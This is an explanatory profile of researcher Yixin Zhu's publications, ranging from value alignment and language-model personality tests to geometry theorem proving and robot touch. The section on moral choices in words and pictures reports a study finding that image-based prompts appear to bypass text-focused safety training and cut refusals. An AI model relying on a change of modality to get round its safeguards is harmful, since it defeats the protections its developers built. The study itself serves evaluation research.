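Learning a person's goals from their behaviour was already an established approach. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017), from the University of California, Berkeley, builds on a model in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. The 2022 study adds communication from the robots to the person, revealing their current estimate so that the person can correct mistakes. The group without explanations, which comes closest to one-way learning, had clearly worse results.

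The values themselves pass only from the commander to the scouts. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes a different situation, in which the person and the robot each have their own goals and there is no single correct answer to find.

The game also avoids the hardest parts of value alignment. The designers chose the four goals, told the robots what they were and kept each goal's importance fixed. Outside a game, people may leave out a goal, change their minds or disagree with one another. The researchers also gave the commanders the percentages to follow. This solves the main problem with the seating study, where nobody knew the true preference, but it means the scouts never had to learn what a participant personally cared about. Yuan and colleagues left testing whether better alignment improves the team's performance for future work.

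Yixin Zhu helped design the experiment, check the data and write the paper. Luyao Yuan and three other researchers did most of the work on the algorithms, and Song-Chun Zhu set the research direction.

### Zhu's own remarks

Zhu discussed the study in an interview reproduced in BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI* (2023). He said that most projects in the same DARPA programme had a "passive machine" and an "active user", who has to work out what the machine is doing. For example, he said, a person can correct a voice assistant, but "it will make the same error the next time you use it", and a robot vacuum cleaner doesn't understand when its owner tries to keep it out of a room.

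In these remarks, Zhu treats alignment as a practical problem of making machines that people can correct. Yuan, not Zhu, made the interview's broader claim that machines which learn human values could help avoid the disasters of science fiction. Zhu's comments are also very different from the language of national strategy that Song-Chun Zhu used with state bodies.

The biography on Zhu's homepage lists functionality, affordance, physics, causality and intent as the common sense he wants to build into machines. It leaves out utility and does not mention alignment. He still works on the subject, and his current preprints include *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*.

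### A personality test for language models

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the personality of language models with a questionnaire adapted from human psychology. Their paper, *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The models they tested are now several generations old.

The questionnaire measures the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Its shorter version has 120 statements, such as "You love to help others", and the model chooses one of five answers from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate". Each answer scores from 1 to 5. Some statements count in reverse, so a model that always picks the same letter gets inconsistent scores. The researchers treated consistent answers about a trait as a sign of a stable personality and compared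 the model's answers with those of 619,150 people.

They concluded that two of the six models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, were as consistent as people. Their figures support this only for Alpaca. On a measure where lower numbers mean more consistent answers, people scored about 1.0 on every trait, while GPT-3.5 scored between 1.2 and 1.8. GPT-3.5 was less consistent on three of the five traits than GPT-NeoX, an older type of model that the researchers said lacked a stable personality.

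In the second half of the study, the researchers tried to change GPT-3.5's personality through instructions. They began with a simple statement, such as telling the model that it is an extraverted person. They added descriptive words from psychology, then had the model write a short portrait of someone with those qualities, which they used as the instruction. To see whether the effect went beyond the questionnaire, they asked the model for short essays about what it would do in imagined situations, and 50 people judged whether the essays showed more or less of the trait.

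| Trait | Score with no instruction | Score with plain request | Score with portrait | Judges who saw an intended increase | Judges who saw an intended decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.50 | 4.12 | 4.54 | 77% | 90% |
| Conscientiousness | 3.83 | 4.96 | 4.92 | 73% | 45% |
| Extraversion | 4.00 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 90% | 92% |
| Agreeableness | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.00 | 88% | 84% |
| Neuroticism | 3.12 | 2.83 | 3.75 | 68% | 74% |

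The portraits clearly worked, but the plain request did just as well for conscientiousness and extraversion. The judges usually recognised the intended change, but fewer than half noticed lower conscientiousness.

The questionnaire tests how a model describes itself, and the essays test how it describes what it would do. Neither shows how it behaves in a real task, where it could make careless mistakes even after describing itself as careful in both tests. Jiang and colleagues also warn that human-like answers do not make a model conscious.

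### Moral choices in words and pictures

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, a preprint from Zhu's group, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models often made different moral choices when a dilemma came as a picture instead of text. This is another reason to be cautious about written answers.

The researchers built a generator that produces dilemmas in the style of a simple video game and can change one detail at a time, such as how many people an action would save or whether the decision-maker benefits. They tested six models on more than 84,000 examples in three formats: a text description, a picture with the description written on it, and a caption the model had produced from that picture. The caption format helps separate the effect of extra detail from the effect of looking at an image.

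When given text, most models were more willing to sacrifice some people if doing so saved many more. LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10 per cent of the time when ten people would die to save one, and about 60 per cent when one would die to save ten. When given pictures, it acted 30 to 35 per cent of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B, a research model with little safety training, rarely acted when given text but almost always did when given pictures. Captions gave results close to those for text, so extra detail alone does not explain the change.

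Some models also became more likely to act in their own interest. When the researchers varied one characteristic of the people in the dilemma, the models' preferences between groups almost disappeared in the picture format. It is worrying when a model stops favouring a human over an animal, but less clearly a fault when it stops favouring poor people over rich ones.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have done most of their safety training on text, and that pictures bypass it. That may be right, but their pictures change two things, since the model must read the words from an image and also sees a scene. A picture containing only the words would help separate these effects. The researchers did check that the models could read the text accurately.

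The effect also varied between models. Gemini-2.5-flash weighed the numbers more consistently across formats than most, though it often refused to answer with text and almost never refused with pictures. The larger of two Qwen models was more consistent than the smaller one. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

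## Collaborators and research groups

Zhu leads the CoRe Lab at Peking University, but many of his papers come from projects that other people lead. Author order is a rough guide to who led a project, because in computer science the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually heads the group behind it. Zhu was first author on three papers between 2015 and 2020 and last author on none. From 2021 to July 2026, he was last author on 38 of 101 papers and first author on none, which is common for someone who has moved from doing research to running a laboratory.

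### The CoRe Lab

The lab works on abstract, visually grounded and interactive reasoning, according to Zhu's homepage. Abstract reasoning means finding the rule behind a pattern, a number puzzle or a chain of causes. Visually grounded reasoning means inferring from a scene what the objects in it are for and what the people in it intend. Interactive reasoning involves acting or communicating, as a robot does when it opens a drawer or explains its plan to a person.

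The lab is part of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Zhu's other post links it to psychology. Of the 38 papers with Zhu as last author, Shiqian Li is first author on six, mostly about physical reasoning. Yuxi Ma and Manjie Xu are first authors on four each. Ma's are about humour, storytelling, mental health and changes in how Chinese texts describe social groups. Co-authorship doesn't prove membership of the lab, and Ma was on BIGAI's staff in 2022.

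In August 2026 Zhu was advertising for a doctoral student to start in autumn 2027 and work on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine. No title on his July 2026 publication list mentions them, so this looks like a new subject for the lab. He was also recruiting postdoctoral researchers on a rolling basis.

### From the classroom to the lab

In *Teaching*, Zhu lists five courses that he teaches alone or with others. Cognitive Reasoning is the closest to his research. As of 2024, Peking University offered it to third- and fourth-year Tong students from both universities, other computing undergraduates and first-year graduate students. The reading includes an early draft of a textbook on visual common sense by Song-Chun Zhu and Yixin Zhu.

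Zhu's *Syllabus and Logistics* sets out an autumn 2026 timetable that begins with affordance and functionality, then covers intuitive physics, causality and tool use, and ends with social common sense and language models. Utility is on the reading list but has no lecture of its own. In the practical exercises, students predict whether a tower of blocks will fall and train a robot to copy demonstrations.

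Teams of four or five students also spend the whole semester on a project, which they must write up in English to the standard of a leading conference. The report and presentation together count for 35 per cent of the grade. Several topics on Peking University's project list are close to papers Zhu has published, including the aerodynamics of cars, the collapse of block towers and what people's written stories reveal about their mental health, so a student who does well on one of these has had some practice at the kind of work the lab does.

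The directed research course is open only to Tong students and runs every semester. Zhu's schedule for autumn 2026 has eight modules, from programming to multi-agent systems, followed by a project from late November to early January. Zhu teaches the modules on cognitive reasoning and robotics, while Siyuan Huang and Zilong Zheng of BIGAI teach computer vision and language. Six Peking University researchers, including Zhu and Chi Zhang, supervise the projects.

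Zhu (2022) lists Liangru Xiang as a teaching assistant on the course for that summer's Tsinghua students. Xiang went on to do research with Zhu and is first author of the 2026 study of levers and doors.

Guangyuan Jiang, who joined Zhu's lab, entered Yuanpei College in 2020 after two years of chemistry competitions at school. In Peking University's April 2025 profile of him, Jiang recalled that he emailed Zhu in spring 2021, when Zhu had just returned to China, and that they talked for about an hour. His account also narrows down the date of Zhu's move.

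Jiang began with small projects and sat in on lab meetings before leading research himself. He also took Cognitive Reasoning, where the homework had no standard answers and students designed their own final reports. When he brought Zhu an idea, Zhu would ask what scientific question lay behind it, what its main hypothesis was, and "so what?"

In 2023 Jiang published four papers with Zhu as last author. He was first author on two of them, the personality study and a test of how machines learn words from a few examples. In 2024 Jiang was a visiting student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where one of his advisers was Joshua Tenenbaum, a co-author of *Dark, Beyond Deep*. By April 2025 he was about to start a doctorate in brain and cognitive sciences at MIT. The profile is university publicity, so his results are probably not typical.

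### Who Zhu writes with

The table lists Zhu's most frequent co-authors, counted from the publication list on Zhu's homepage as of 9 July 2026. It uses the year in each entry's label and excludes the 2011 report on phone security. The psychology school's list includes a few early papers that the homepage omits, so counts from it would differ slightly.

| Co-author | 2015–2020 (41 papers) | 2021–2026 (101 papers) |
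|---|---|---|
| Song-Chun Zhu | 39 | 40 |
| Siyuan Qi | 14 | 0 |
| Hangxin Liu | 13 | 17 |
| Chenfanfu Jiang | 10 | 3 |
| Siyuan Huang | 8 | 25 |
| Hongjing Lu | 8 | 1 |
| Mark Edmonds | 8 | 2 |
| Feng Gao | 8 | 0 |
| Xu Xie | 8 | 3 |
| Chi Zhang | 7 | 22 |
| Ziyuan Jiao | 1 | 14 |
| Tengyu Liu | 0 | 17 |

Song-Chun Zhu is an author on 14 of the 17 papers from 2021 but only two of the 19 from the first half of 2026.

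Most of the UCLA colleagues who still write regularly with Zhu also went to Beijing. Siyuan Huang is at BIGAI, and so is Hangxin Liu, according to the affiliations listed in *Embedding high-resolution touch across robotic hands enables adaptive human-like grasping* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024). Chi Zhang was at BIGAI in 2024, and the autumn 2026 course schedule lists him at Peking University.

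Tao Gao, second author on *Dark, Beyond Deep*, stayed at UCLA. Gao's Visual Intelligence Lab has continued much of the research programme set out in that paper. Gao and Zhu published six papers together in 2021 and 2022, but Zhu's publication list includes no later ones.

Zhu is last author on 18 of his 22 papers with Chi Zhang since 2021. Siyuan Huang is last author on 18 of his 25 papers with Zhu, and Hangxin Liu on 12 of 17. The author order suggests that the reasoning papers with Zhang were mostly CoRe Lab work, while Zhu more often contributed to projects that Huang and Liu led.

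### Puzzles and geometry with Chi Zhang

RAVEN, from 2019, is a collection of puzzles in the style of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of shapes with the last square empty, and the solver chooses the missing picture from eight options. Chi Zhang is the first of the paper's five authors, and Zhu is the fourth.

Other researchers later found that a program could find the right answer in RAVEN without looking at the grid. The RAVEN team had made each wrong option by changing one feature of the right one. If the right answer is a large black triangle, for example, the wrong ones might include a large black square, a small black triangle and a large grey triangle. Most of the options are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so a program can choose the option with the most common features. A high score on the original test is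 therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

On the *IQ* topic page of his website, Zhu groups his later work on abstract reasoning with TongGeometry, a system that proves geometry theorems. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduced the system, which invents and solves problems like those in school mathematics olympiads. Zhu is the seventh of eight authors and one of three corresponding authors, who answer questions about the paper.

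Solving a hard geometry problem often requires an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that isn't in the problem statement. TongGeometry invents problems by building diagrams one step at a time and working out what must be true of each. It then traces each result back to the parts of the diagram that it depends on. If the proof needs a point or line that the problem statement can leave out, the system has found a problem that calls for an auxiliary construction. It produced 6.7 billion such problems in 30 days on 10,368 processor cores.

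The researchers used these problems to train two language models. When TongGeometry works on a new problem, one model suggests what to add to the diagram and the other estimates how many steps remain. A set of logical rules then checks what follows, so the language models guide the search but do not write the proof.

The table shows how many problems each solver completed. The first set comes from 23 years of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the researchers assembled the second from a wider range of competitions. AlphaGeometry is an earlier system from Google DeepMind.

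| Solver | IMO problems (of 30) | Wider set (of 225) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 102 |
| Average IMO gold medallist | 25.9 | not available |
| TongGeometry, rules only | 18 | 101 |
| TongGeometry without step estimates | 28 | 177 |
| TongGeometry | 30 | 183 |

The language model that suggests constructions accounted for most of the improvement. Adding step estimates solved only two more problems in the first set and six more in the second, although those two were the hardest in the first set. TongGeometry ran on a desktop-class machine with one graphics card and took at most 38 minutes per problem.

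The wider set of 225 problems is a less independent test than the IMO problems because it comes from the same pool that the researchers used to guide their search for training material, though they state that none of the 225 was in the training data. They also compare their system with the early 2024 version of AlphaGeometry, released two years before the journal version of their paper. In the journal version, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) limit the claim of beating top human competitors to "this specific dataset".

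A former IMO gold medallist and a student on China's national team reviewed a batch of TongGeometry's invented problems, and the researchers submitted ten to competitions. The organisers of a 2024 Beijing competition chose one as their only geometry problem, and two others reached the shortlist of an American olympiad. The 2024 abstract calls all three "selected in real competitions", which is generous for the two that were only shortlisted. Because human experts chose what to submit, the result is better evidence that TongGeometry's billions of problems include good ones than that it can find them alone.

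China Daily (2026) credits the TongGeometry research to BIGAI and several parts of Peking University, including the psychology school and the Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Zhu's place in the author list suggests that TongGeometry was a joint project that Chi Zhang led, not a product of the CoRe Lab.

### Touch with Hangxin Liu

In 2017 Hangxin Liu, Zhu and others at UCLA built a glove that measures the pose of the hand and also the forces on it, which a camera cannot record. The robot in the 2019 medicine-bottle study learned from people wearing a glove of this kind. Zhu is fifth of eight authors on the glove paper in his own list, but sixth of nine on Peking University's psychology page, which includes an extra name.

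Zhu has continued to work on gloves. Hangxin Liu led a 2023 design that can switch between recording real grasps and virtual ones, and Zhu was seventh of its eight authors. In 2026 Zhu was last of eight authors on a paper about a glove that tracks hand movements 800 times a second, and Liu was not a co-author.

The two also worked on giving robots a sense of touch. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) built the F-TAC Hand, a robot hand with touch sensors over 70 per cent of its surface that can pick out details 0.1 mm across. Queen Mary University of London's *Robotic hand with human-like touch set to revolutionise dexterous manipulation* shows it forming 33 types of human grasp. These figures don't measure how often the hand keeps hold of an object.

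Zhu is ninth of twelve authors on the F-TAC paper, but he is also a corresponding author with Hangxin Liu and Kaspar Althoefer, so he probably had a larger part in it than ninth place suggests. Zihang Zhao, the first author, has since led work on using touch to open objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers, with Zhu as last author. Zhu was also last of seven authors, and Hangxin Liu fifth, on a 2024 paper about an 8 mm touch sensor for robot-assisted surgery.

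### Rooms, people and humanoid robots with Siyuan Huang

Zhu and Siyuan Huang first worked together on the layout of rooms. In two 2018 papers, they and colleagues developed programs that reconstruct a room in three dimensions from a single photograph. This is difficult because a small chair nearby and a large one further away can look the same in a picture. One of the programs estimates the objects, the shape of the room and the position of the camera together, so each estimate constrains the others. Both papers have six authors. Siyuan Huang is first on both, and Zhu is third on one and fourth on the other.

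The group then added people to the rooms. A 2019 paper, on which Zhu is fourth of six authors, reconstructs both a room and the person in it, using how people handle furniture to help work out where everything is. By 2022 the group was generating new movements for a virtual person from written instructions, such as to walk to a chair and sit on it. Zhu is fourth of six authors on that paper and eighth of nine on a 2024 paper about larger collections of human movement. Siyuan Huang is last author on the 2022 and 2024 papers.

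More recently the collaboration has moved from animated people to humanoid robots. A 2025 paper is about controlling a humanoid's whole body remotely during long tasks. Small errors can build up, so the system keeps checking the robot's position and correcting it. Zhu is sixth of seven authors. UniAct, a preprint that Zhu lists among his work on vision-language models, is about humanoids that follow several kinds of instruction. He is tenth of eleven authors on that one. Siyuan Huang is last author on both papers.

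Zhu has led some of this work himself. He is the last author, and Siyuan Huang the second-to-last, of a 2026 paper on generating and editing human movement from text. The shared subject goes back to the 2016 seat study, which also placed simulated bodies in scanned rooms, but the later programs have to produce a whole movement rather than judge a single pose.

### Chips and brains

Two of Zhu's most prominent papers of 2026 come from other groups at Peking University. The one in *Science* describes a computing system built from phase-change memristors, electronic parts that can store a value and calculate with it in the same place. Ordinary computers lose time moving data between memory and processor. The new system models how shapes deform and responds in under 10 milliseconds, which could help a machine react to physical events as they happen.

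Lei Cai is the first of the 17 authors, Zhu the thirteenth and Yuchao Yang the last. Shiqian Li and Ruihong Shen, the fifth and sixth authors, also wrote the 2026 *Neural Force Field* paper with Zhu. The CoRe Lab may therefore have helped with the physical modelling, while the chip came from hardware researchers. Yaoyu Tao, the second author, also worked on *Neural Force Field* and, with a colleague, teaches the hardware module of Zhu's directed research course.

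The *Nature Human Behaviour* paper compares artificial neural networks with human brains, including those of people with brain damage, and concludes that language influences visual perception. Haoyang Chen is first author, Zhu is seventh of eight, and Yanchao Bi is last. Peking University's *People* lists Bi as a professor in both the psychology school and the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the same two departments as Zhu.
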